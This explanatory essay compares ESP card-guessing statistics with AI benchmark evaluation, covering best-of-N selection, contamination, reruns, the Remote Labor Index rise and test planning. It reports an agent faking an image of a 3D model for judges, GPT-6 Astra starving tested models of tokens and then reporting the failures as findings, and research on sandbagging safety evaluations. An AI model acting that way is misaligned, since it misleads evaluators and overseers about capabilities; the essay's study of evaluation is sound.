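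These failures are easier to judge by effect size, the z-score divided by the square root of the number of trials, because it doesn't grow with the number of trials. On a five-choice test it equals the hit rate's excess over chance divided by 0.4, so Rhine's 28.2% gives an effect size of 0.204. Pratt's 15 less selected students at Duke had an effect size of 0.036. The table shows how far above chance the other departments could have expected to score at each rate, assuming that each of Jastrow's "tests" was one guess.

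| Series | Guesses | Expected z-score at Rhine's overall rate | Expected z-score at the rate of Pratt's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 25,064 | 32 | 5.7 |
| Colgate | 40,000 | 41 | 7.2 |
| Southern Methodist | 75,000 | 56 | 9.8 |
| Glasgow | 6,650 | 17 | 2.9 |
| London | 105,000 | 66 | 11.6 |

Bad luck can't explain failures this large. Cox thought the discrepancy with Duke must come from either uncontrolled factors in the procedure or differences between the subjects. Pratt's students, whom nobody had picked for high scores, did better than Cox's, which Rhine couldn't explain by arguing that high scorers are rare. Jastrow's list has its own selection problem, since it left out successes and any experiment he didn't consider rigid.

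The most spectacular of those successes came from Bernard Riess, a psychologist at Hunter College in New York. In 1937 he reported that a woman guessing cards from her own home had averaged 18.2 hits over 74 runs, about 57 standard deviations above chance. After an illness she made ten more runs and averaged 5.3, about what guessing would give. The second series does not support the first. The drop is much too large for luck to explain, so either she had lost an ability or something about the test had changed.

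Stuart moved from Duke to Stanford and obtained significant results there between 1942 and 1944. The Psi Encyclopedia says a 1962 status report from Stanford wrongly described his work as a failure. His Stanford studies count as repeats in a new place by the same experimenter.

At Duke itself, high scorers became hard to find once the laboratory tightened its procedures, according to a 1984 article from the Center for Inquiry, a skeptics' organization. In an experiment by Pratt and J. L. Woodruff, which Rhine praised for its careful controls, only one of 32 subjects scored high. The group made one more hit than expected by chance in every 200 trials, an effect size of about 0.0125, or one-sixteenth of the size in Rhine's book. You would expect this decline in scores if leaks had supplied most of the earlier extra hits, though parapsychologists have also blamed the less relaxed atmosphere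 of strict tests.

### What the meta-analyses found

In *Future Telling*, Honorton and Ferrari (1989) combined 309 forced-choice precognition studies from 1935 to 1987, with nearly two million trials. In these tests the experimenter selects the target at random after the subject guesses, so the subject can't glimpse it first. Honorton and Ferrari left out studies by Soal and Walter J. Levy because the two investigators' work was unreliable.

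The average effect size was 0.020. On a five-choice test, that is a hit rate of 20.8%, or one more hit than chance in every 125 guesses. The combined z-score was 11.4, and 30% of the studies were significant at the 5% level. But the individual z-scores ranged from −5.1 to 19.6. After Honorton and Ferrari dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the studies, the effect size fell to 0.012 and the combined z-score to 6.0.

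They also scored each study on eight points of quality, including whether the experimenters had fixed the number of trials in advance. Better studies did not have smaller effects. Subjects chosen for earlier success averaged 0.051, and unselected subjects averaged 0.008. If the true effect were 0.008, the expected z-scores for the five series in the table above would be only 0.7 to 2.6. Their failure is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as Rhine's, but weak evidence against one this small.

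*Meta-analysis of ESP studies, 1987-2010* (Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio, 2012) found an average effect of 0.01 across 72 later studies that included telepathy and clairvoyance. Storm and Tressoldi (2023) added studies published from 2011 to 2022.

| Studies | Number | Effect size | Equivalent hit rate with five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorton and Ferrari, all | 309 | 0.020 | 20.8% |
| Honorton and Ferrari, trimmed | 248 | 0.012 | 20.5% |
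| Storm and colleagues, without outliers | 72 | 0.01 | 20.4% |
| Storm and Tressoldi, new studies with hit rates | 52 | −0.004 | 19.8% |
| The same, without 14 outliers | 38 | 0.02 | 20.8% |
| Storm and Tressoldi, 1987–2022, without outliers | 141 | 0.02 | 20.8% |

Among the new studies, those that reported hit rates averaged slightly below chance until Storm and Tressoldi removed 14 outliers. Seven of these were extremely low results from two papers. In the older studies, removing outliers weakened the case for ESP, lowering the average from 0.04 to 0.02. But in the new studies, whether the average is above or below chance depends on a decision that Storm and Tressoldi made after seeing the scores. They had also predicted that effects would rise between 2011 and 2022, but found a significant decline.

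They argued that publication bias was unlikely because only 29% of the 179 studies were significant before they removed outliers, and selective publication should have produced a much larger share. But pure guessing can produce 29% without extreme selection. If researchers publish all the significant studies and one in eight of the rest, then from every 100 studies they will publish about 5 significant ones and 12 others, so 29% of the published studies will be significant.

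### Utts's case and the critics' answer

Utts argues that critics are wrong to judge repetition by counting significant results, because a small study of a real but small effect will usually miss the significance threshold, which makes a consistent effect look erratic. She illustrated this with two imaginary professors testing results against a hit rate of 25%. Professor A gets 33 and then 36 hits in two experiments of 100 trials, both significant. Professor B spreads her 200 trials over ten small studies. When Utts asked an audience who had demonstrated their theory, about 20 people voted for A and one for B, although B had 71 hits in total and A had 69.

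Her best example of an effect that repeats comes from the ganzfeld experiments, in which a person relaxes with white noise and red light and tries to identify which of four pictures or film clips someone else is viewing. Earlier studies had a hit rate of 38%, against 25% expected by chance. After the psychologist Ray Hyman criticized them, Honorton built an automated version to remove the flaws. It produced 122 hits in 355 sessions, or 34%, 4.1 standard deviations above chance. One series of 25 sessions had 16 hits, but the rate without it was still 32%.

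Hyman called these results intriguing and wanted to see whether independent laboratories could reproduce them, since all the automated sessions had taken place in one laboratory. He was less impressed by the meta-analyses. The people who rated the ganzfeld studies' quality knew the results, and Hyman reported that changing one rating of one investigator could reverse the conclusion about whether better studies had smaller effects. He later wrote that meta-analysis had "serious limitations" for showing that experiments are repeatable. Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio replied that researchers in every field use it to clarify results that are ambiguous in individual studies.

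Diaconis doubted that reanalyzing published papers could be enough, because the worst flaws are hard to recognize from a written account and are often found only when skilled observers attend the experiment. In his comment on Utts's paper, he said that outsiders should take a trial seriously only if a magician or a psychologist experienced in such tests takes part.

Utts is right that a nonsignificant repeat can agree with the original result. But when the pooled effect is one extra hit in 125 guesses, recording one false hit every five runs would produce the whole effect.

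### Bem's experiments and the Transparent Psi Project

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading psychology journal, claiming that people can respond to random events that haven't happened yet. In the first, 100 students chose which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer then picked the picture's position at random. The students were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures and 49.8% for the others. The result for erotic pictures is based on about 1,560 trials and is 2.4 standard deviations above chance.

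*Feeling the future* (2015), a meta-analysis that Bem coauthored, pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and found a combined z-score of 6.4. Without Bem's own experiments, the average effect was about a third smaller but still significant. The collection mixed exact repeats with modified versions, and not all of the experimenters had published their plans in advance.

Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) ran a much stricter test, the Transparent Psi Project. Supporters and opponents of Bem's claim agreed on the design beforehand. Ten laboratories repeated the first experiment, and their software sent the data to a public archive as participants responded, so nobody could drop a session unnoticed. The plan allowed five looks at the data, the first at 37,836 erotic trials and the last at 136,080. The team would stop early only if the evidence favored one hypothesis over the other by a factor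 of at least 25.

They stopped at the first look, with a hit rate of 49.89%. That is 0.4 standard deviations below chance, whereas Bem's hit rate would have been about 12 above. The test was also large enough to provide evidence about the much smaller effects in the meta-analyses. An effect size of 0.02 would give 51% on a two-choice test, which is 3.9 standard deviations above chance in that many trials. An effect of 0.005 would have been too small to detect, and the result applies only to this task. Still, it is better evidence about Bem's first experiment than another pooled average would be, because everyone could see the rules and all the trials.

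### New test sets that match the old ones

For an AI benchmark, the equivalent of a new deck is a set of questions built by the same method as the original. If models have adapted to the old questions, their scores should fall on the new ones. But scores also fall if the new questions are harder, so a drop in every model's score doesn't show that the models hadn't improved. Comparing the gains from one model to the next is more informative. If a new model beats its predecessor by 6 points on the old questions and 5 on the new, most of the gain remains, even if both models score about 10 points lower on the new questions.

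Two studies from 2019 made this distinction clear. ImageNet was then the standard test of image recognition, and for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their order stayed nearly the same, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, covered more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one set of data while they work and the organizers rank them on another. It found little sign that repeated use of the first set had inflated the scores.

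Much of the ImageNet drop came from how the photographs were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by the share of people who agreed that a picture showed its label. They estimated that share from a few judgments per picture, so some pictures qualified by luck and were less clear than they seemed. This made the new test harder, an example of regression to the mean. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) corrected for the effect in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and could attribute all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop to it.

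Language models raise a different problem, because their training data may contain the test itself. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on about 1,200 new problems that people had written to match it in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, a drop too large to be due to chance, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

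### Questions written after training

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. *MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs that models had been trained on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school contest, but the best models also did well on hard contests held after the models were released. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on new problems, enough for a gold medal.

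The drop was larger in software. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent programming issues and ran the same agent and model on these new tasks and on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 43% of the old tasks and 19% of the new ones. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but task selection may too, because people had screened the old tasks to remove unclear or unfair ones, while an automated process selected the new ones. Results from one agent also can't show how much of its lead over earlier agents remained on the new tasks.

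Comparing training methods shows more directly whether a gain is real. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29 points, but rewarding answers at random still raised it by 21. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 55% of cases. It could not do this for any problem in a newer set. When Wu and colleagues trained models on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards still improved performance, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Shao and colleagues attributed the original gain to a strengthened habit of reasoning in computer code rather than to memorization, but under either explanation, only the gain from correct rewards carried over to new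 material.

Older questions can also remove the luck of selection, as long as they weren't used to choose the winner. This is why Xu and colleagues could check their leaderboard correction by splitting each benchmark in half.

### Independent reruns

Small tests also need repeated runs on the same questions. AIME has 15 problems, and researchers usually combine the year's two versions into a test of 30, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran recently published models under common conditions with many seeds in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). On small tests like this one, the standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points.

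Suppose two equally good models each have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The gap between a single run of each then has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so a published gain of 5 points is weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging ten runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the gap to 2.7 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most of the models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had improved much less than their developers had reported. Some of these gains also did not carry over to the following year's AIME. Models trained on worked examples did better, and their improvements mostly carried over to the newer problems.

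More seeds can't replace new questions, because a model that has memorized ten of the 30 answers will get those ten right with almost any seed. An outside team can rerun the old test to check whether the developer picked a lucky seed or a favorable setting, but it needs its own questions to check whether the model had seen the answers.

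## How much of an AI benchmark gain these errors can explain

Choosing the best of several scores easily produces a one-point lead, but no realistic number of tries could produce a 20-point gain. On a 500-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 50% gets scores with a standard deviation of 2.24 points. The table shows how many points a developer gains on average by testing equally good versions, each on its own random set of questions, and reporting only the best score.

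| Versions tried (N) | Average gain from reporting the best | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 6.8 points |
| 10,000 | 8.6 points | 9.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 points | 11.8 points |

Going from 100 versions to a million takes 10,000 times as much testing and adds only 5.3 points.

The last column holds even if the versions differ in ability or tend to get the same questions right. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages. On n questions, the chance that one version scores at least t above its true accuracy is at most e^(−2nt²), with t written as a fraction. Among N versions, the expected number of such lucky scores is therefore at most N × e^(−2nt²), which falls below one when t passes

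√(ln N ÷ 2n)

The winner's average overstatement can't exceed this amount. N would have to be more than 10¹⁷ for luck to add an average of 20 points on a 500-question benchmark.

A one-point lead on the same test is five questions, which is less than a developer gains on average by picking the higher-scoring of two equally good versions. Many leaderboard records are set by margins that small, including about half of those that Xu and colleagues examined on SWE-bench Verified.

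### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The score is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects.

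The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the scores Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table converts these percentages into numbers of projects and compares each agent with the one above it, as if each had been tested on its own random set of 240 projects.

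| Agent | Score | Projects out of 240 | Lead over the row above, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 | |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 4.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 1.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 4.8 |

Luck could easily explain the first step, from six projects to ten, and Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra. It could not plausibly explain the whole rise. If every agent's true rate were still 2.5%, the best of 100 agents would complete about 13 projects and the best of a million about 21, or just under 9%, whereas Fable 5.2 completed 99.

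Even if luck played no part, the rise could be misleading because the setup changed along with the models. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a separate "critic" agent that sent poor work back for revision. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The gain therefore measures the combined effect of the new models and the new setup. Running one of the 2025 models in the new setup would show how much each contributed.

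Judging can introduce larger errors than selection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average score for earlier models matched the 3.3% given by human judges. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. Dividing Fable 5.2's score by 2.9, the larger of the two ratios between automated and human scores, would give 14%, still more than five times the score at launch.

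Fable 5's result also shows how to handle an unfinished test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 had completed 35 of them, or 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, and if it had completed them all, 23.8%. Even the lower figure is well above the next-best model's 8.3%, so the missing results couldn't have changed the order. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240.

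### Why training toward the test escapes the limit

The limit on selection applies only to choosing among finished scores. A developer who uses the scores to build the next version can gain much more.

Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a program submits 100 sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the program reverses every answer in that set. The sets now score about 51.8% on average. For each question, the program then takes the majority answer across the 100 sets. Its final submission averages 64%, compared with 55.6% for the best of the 100 original sets. With 1,000 sets, it would average 87%. On new questions, the program would average 50%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in *The Ladder* (2015).

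Developers can adapt a model to a test by seeing which kinds of question it gets wrong and training it on similar ones. This may teach the model a useful skill, or only patterns specific to that test. If the training data contain the answers themselves, the score can rise to 100% without any improvement on new questions.

The opportunity to adapt to a test can inflate scores only slightly, as Roelofs and colleagues found for Kaggle competitions. But entrants there didn't have the whole internet as training data.

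Rhine's subjects could not adapt in this way. After a proper shuffle, nothing they had learned about one deck helped with the next, so only a leak or a recording error could have produced a lasting surplus of hits. AI benchmarks often keep the same questions for years, and developers have a commercial reason to do well on them, though buyers may care less about the scores than developers hope. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, seven of whom chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew. The researchers distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The sample was small and recruited through one university and its contacts, so the result may not hold for companies buying AI.

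### Evidence that card scores could not provide

In Rhine's tests, the first alternative explanation for a high score was luck, and random guessing would average 5 hits a run. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a high score on AI tests that require finished work. Random output would not complete an architecture project, so an agent that completes 38 of them has some ability. The disputes are about how much ability it has, how widely that ability applies and whether another model has more.

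Gains also tend to recur across tests and developers. In July, three new models from two companies all beat every earlier score on the Remote Labor Index. The top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, come from three companies. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A model no better than its predecessor would outscore it on ten out of ten unrelated tests only about once in 1,000 times.

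This argument is weaker when the tests reward the same habits or the developer chooses which results to publish. Anthropic's charts for Fable 5.2 include some unflattering results. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that the model barely beats Opus 5.5 on some tests and does worse on a few, while its gain on the Remote Labor Index stands out.

Some AI results, such as mathematical proofs, can also be checked one at a time. In card guessing, a lucky hit looks exactly like a hit from ESP, so only the total can count as evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign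 error.

The model solved or made partial progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried, or about 9%. A reader who saw only the manuscripts might think it could solve most of them. But selection doesn't affect whether a particular proof is correct. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. If the code passes and states the right theorem, the theorem is true however many other problems the model failed to solve.

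Some demonstrations are also persuasive on their own because a computer can check them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. A model can't do this by luck, though it doesn't require discovering a new theorem.

### When the best of many attempts is the right measure

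Counting only the best attempt is appropriate if the user wants to know whether a system can ever solve a problem, because one verified success shows that it can. Measuring how often the system succeeds requires counting every attempt.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A mathematician with a proof checker can run all 100 and keep any correct proof. A customer who asks once and can't check the answer gets a correct one only 1% of the time.

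An imperfect checker puts the user somewhere in between. If it accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones, then 100 attempts produce on average one correct answer and two wrong ones that pass, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts produces more correct answers but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

How much extra attempts would help depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems, which an average success rate doesn't show. A model that solves 9% of 4,000 problems on the first try might have a 9% chance on every problem, so ten independent attempts at each would solve about 61% of them. Or it might always solve the same 9% and never the others, so further attempts would add nothing. Testers can distinguish these cases by running the same problems several times and recording which ones the model solves.

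The critic agent on the Remote Labor Index is a legitimate way of using several attempts, because a customer could also use a critic agent. The score is a fair measure of what the whole system delivers within its budget, but it would mislead someone who expected the same quality from a first draft.

### When a developer gains from a low score

On a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, a high score can delay a model's release or oblige the developer to add safeguards, so the developer could gain by reporting the lowest score instead of the highest. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the lowest of 100 independent scores on 500 questions averages 44.4%. These tests often have far fewer questions, and on 50 questions the lowest of only ten scores averages 39%.

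The same effect occurs at the bottom of leaderboards. Xu and colleagues point out that among models with equal ability, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. Readers seldom worry about the low scores because developers don't advertise them, but on a safety test, the low score may be the one the developer publishes.

Developers can also lower a score without running many tests, by using a weak prompt, withholding tools or setting a small budget. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) discusses the incentive to do this and defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, by either the developer or the model. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary questions. This shows that selective underperformance is possible, but not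 that any developer has used it to pass a safety test.

A test for dangerous capabilities should usually measure whether a model can ever do the task, because someone who wants to misuse it can keep trying. Testers should therefore report the best result from a serious effort. The Center for AI Safety took this approach on the Remote Labor Index, giving agents generous resources so that a weak setup would not understate their abilities. On a commercial leaderboard, reporting the average would be more honest.

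A model that scores zero in 30 attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate as high as 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, a user who also made 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit below 1%.

### What the gains mean for actual work

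People who think benchmark progress is mostly real can point to gains far larger than selection could produce, human judges who compare AI work with a professional's, and proofs checked by computer. They can also point to changes in what people use AI for. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that they dropped a basic charting task from their study of AI at work because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

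Dropping a task that models can already do lowers their average score. If the charting task had stayed in as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had earned full marks on it, its average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. Many benchmark designers replace easy questions with harder ones, so models can improve while their scores stay flat.

People who think reported scores mislead usually accept that models have improved. They object that scores are a poor measure of how useful a model is. Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Benchmarks are often designed to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The tests may also have faults. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October, one was rated "Verified," three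 were "Flawed," and four had too little information for a verdict.

Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, lists scores on the public tasks of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and on its own extension of the benchmark. Of the five models shown, Fable 5 had the lowest public score, 78.6%, and the highest extended score, 65.3%. Grok 4.6 had the highest public score, 86.0%, but scored only 61.8% on the extension. Harder tasks alone don't explain why one model's score fell 13 points and the other's fell 24. Some developers may have trained their models on tasks like the public ones, or Fable 5 may cope better with difficult work. Mercor's comparison can't separate these explanations.

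Epoch's study of AI at work is the clearest example of the gap. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work, and graders scored the results against the standard Epoch expects of employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and every piece of work would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so small a token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

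In November, Hong (2026) tested the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than its predecessor on the index, but no higher on average on the work tasks. If the tasks and grading were the same in both months, whatever improved its benchmark scores did not help with Epoch's work.

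The 17-point gap is uncertain because the study has so few tasks. If there were still 11 tasks and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of 9 points. The 17-point gap would then be only 1.9 standard errors above zero.

Another November test put the models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Both results could be right, because the two tests cover different work. An overall index hides such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software, so Fable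 5.1 was the better choice for writing code.

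## Planning and reporting a test that can be trusted

A model can lead on one kind of work and trail on another, so a tester first has to decide what the test is for. The remaining choices are the baseline, primary score, sample size, stopping rule, permitted variants, held-out items, analysis and what to publish. Making these choices before seeing results prevents most of the errors described so far.

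### The question, the baseline and the primary score

Saying that model A is better than model B can mean that it does better on the 500 problems in a particular test, or that it does better on problems like them. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, but its error bars are wider because they include the chance variation in which problems are on the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

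In a card test, the tester calculates the baseline. When comparing models, the tester can copy the other model's published score for free, but that score may come from a different setup. Rerunning the other model costs money but gives results for each item, which make the comparison much more precise.

The tester also has to choose between giving both models the same prompt and giving each its best one. A shared prompt keeps the conditions equal but may suit one model badly. Separate prompts are closer to how customers work, but they favor the model whose prompt gets more tuning, so each model should get the same number of tuning attempts. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, bases this choice on the purpose of the test but requires the same grading for every model.

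Several scores are more informative than one, but they also give the tester several chances to get a favorable result. A good compromise is to name one primary score in advance and report the others as secondary.

### How many trials or items

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose a card tester wants 90% power to tell a 25% hit rate from the 20% expected by guessing, with a one-sided false-positive rate of 5%. The number of trials is

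n = [(1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 1.282 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) ÷ 0.05]²

The 1.645 sets the false-positive rate and the 1.282 sets the power. The test needs about 590 trials, or 24 runs. Over 24 runs, guessing averages 120 hits, the subject needs 137 to pass, and someone with a true rate of 25% averages 150. Smaller effects require far more trials. Detecting a rate of 20.8%, the average in Honorton and Ferrari's meta-analysis, would take about 21,700.

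When two models answer the same items, their results should be compared item by item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison because hard items tend to lower both scores and easy items tend to raise both, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. In the earlier example of 440 correct answers against 432, the gap had a standard deviation of 10.6 questions when each model answered different questions. If both models instead answered the same questions, and only A was right on 28 and only B on 20, the standard deviation would be √48, or 6.9.

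With pass-or-fail items, the difference on each item is 1, 0 or −1. If the models disagree on a share d of the items and the true lead is δ, the variance of that difference is d − δ². For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the number of items is

n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

Detecting a 2-point lead when two models disagree on 15% of items therefore takes 10.5 × 0.1496 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,900 items. Lowering the power from 90% to 80% reduces this to about 2,900. Without pairing, two models scoring 81% and 79% would each need about 8,400 items at 90% power.

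A 500-item benchmark is too small to reliably detect a true lead of 2 points. The standard deviation of the observed lead is 1.7 points, so an observed lead must reach 3.4 points to be significant, and a true lead of 2 points produces a significant result only about one time in five. When it does, the published figure overstates the true lead by at least 1.4 points. The smallest true lead that 500 items would detect 90% of the time is about 5.6 points.

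Asking each question several times takes less work than writing new ones, and it reduces the effect of luck in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and 80% power, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers would lower it only a little further, because the luck in the choice of questions remains. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the behavior under test.

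### Clustered items and small tests

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

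A planner can estimate in advance how much precision a test will lose to clustering. If every group has m items and results within a group correlate at r, the variance of the mean score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 50 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 500 items give about as much precision as 180 independent ones. For a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the differences within a group, which may be smaller than the correlation between the raw scores.

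Miller's intervals also rely on the bell curve, which fits badly when there are few questions. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests it did so even less often. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the usual formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Wilson interval includes every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed score, where the standard deviation is calculated from that possible accuracy.

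Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score and Bayesian intervals for small paired or clustered tests. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which favored it. When they varied the distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the usual formula. They agree with Miller about tests with thousands of items, so their disagreement matters mostly for small specialist benchmarks.

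An exact calculation is also easy for a small paired test. If two models are equally good and only one of them is right on eight of 50 items, each of those eight results is like a fair coin toss. The difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level only if the same model is right on all eight, because a 7–1 split has a p-value of 0.07.

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, does this with scores of 83 and 87 out of 100. But this check can miss a real difference. For example, scores of 415 and 435 out of 500 have overlapping 95% intervals. If exactly one model is right on only 40 of the items, the higher-scoring model is right on 30 of those and the other on 10, which is 3.2 standard deviations from an even split.

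### Stopping, permitted variants and held-out items

A fixed number of items is the simplest stopping rule to check. A sequential plan can save money but needs its thresholds set in advance. A third option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which model is ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which it says keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable. A rule like this needs a sound confidence interval, because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when a model gets its first five items right.

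Researchers can either freeze one configuration or search variants for a good one. Freezing avoids selection but may understate what a model can do. Searching is fair if it uses items separate from those in the final test. The international network suggests exploring on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

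Splitting a benchmark by those percentages makes it harder to get enough statistical power. On a 500-item benchmark, they leave 100 to 150 items for the final score, and the standard deviation of a lead rises from 1.7 points to between 3 and 4. The network describes the split as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. A tester comparing models with similar scores would do better to tune on a few dozen items and save the rest for the final score, or to tune on a different benchmark.

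Anyone can check a result on public held-out items, but developers may train on them. Private items avoid that problem, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. ISED suggests publishing part of a test and using the unpublished part as a control. In August 2026, NIST began a program that tests models on blind datasets. Bordoloi (2026) reports that the program will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

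The analysis plan should also cover failures. A tester can count a crashed run, a refusal or a pass obtained by cheating as a miss, drop it, or rerun it. The tester should make that choice before seeing the scores, because it can change the result. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

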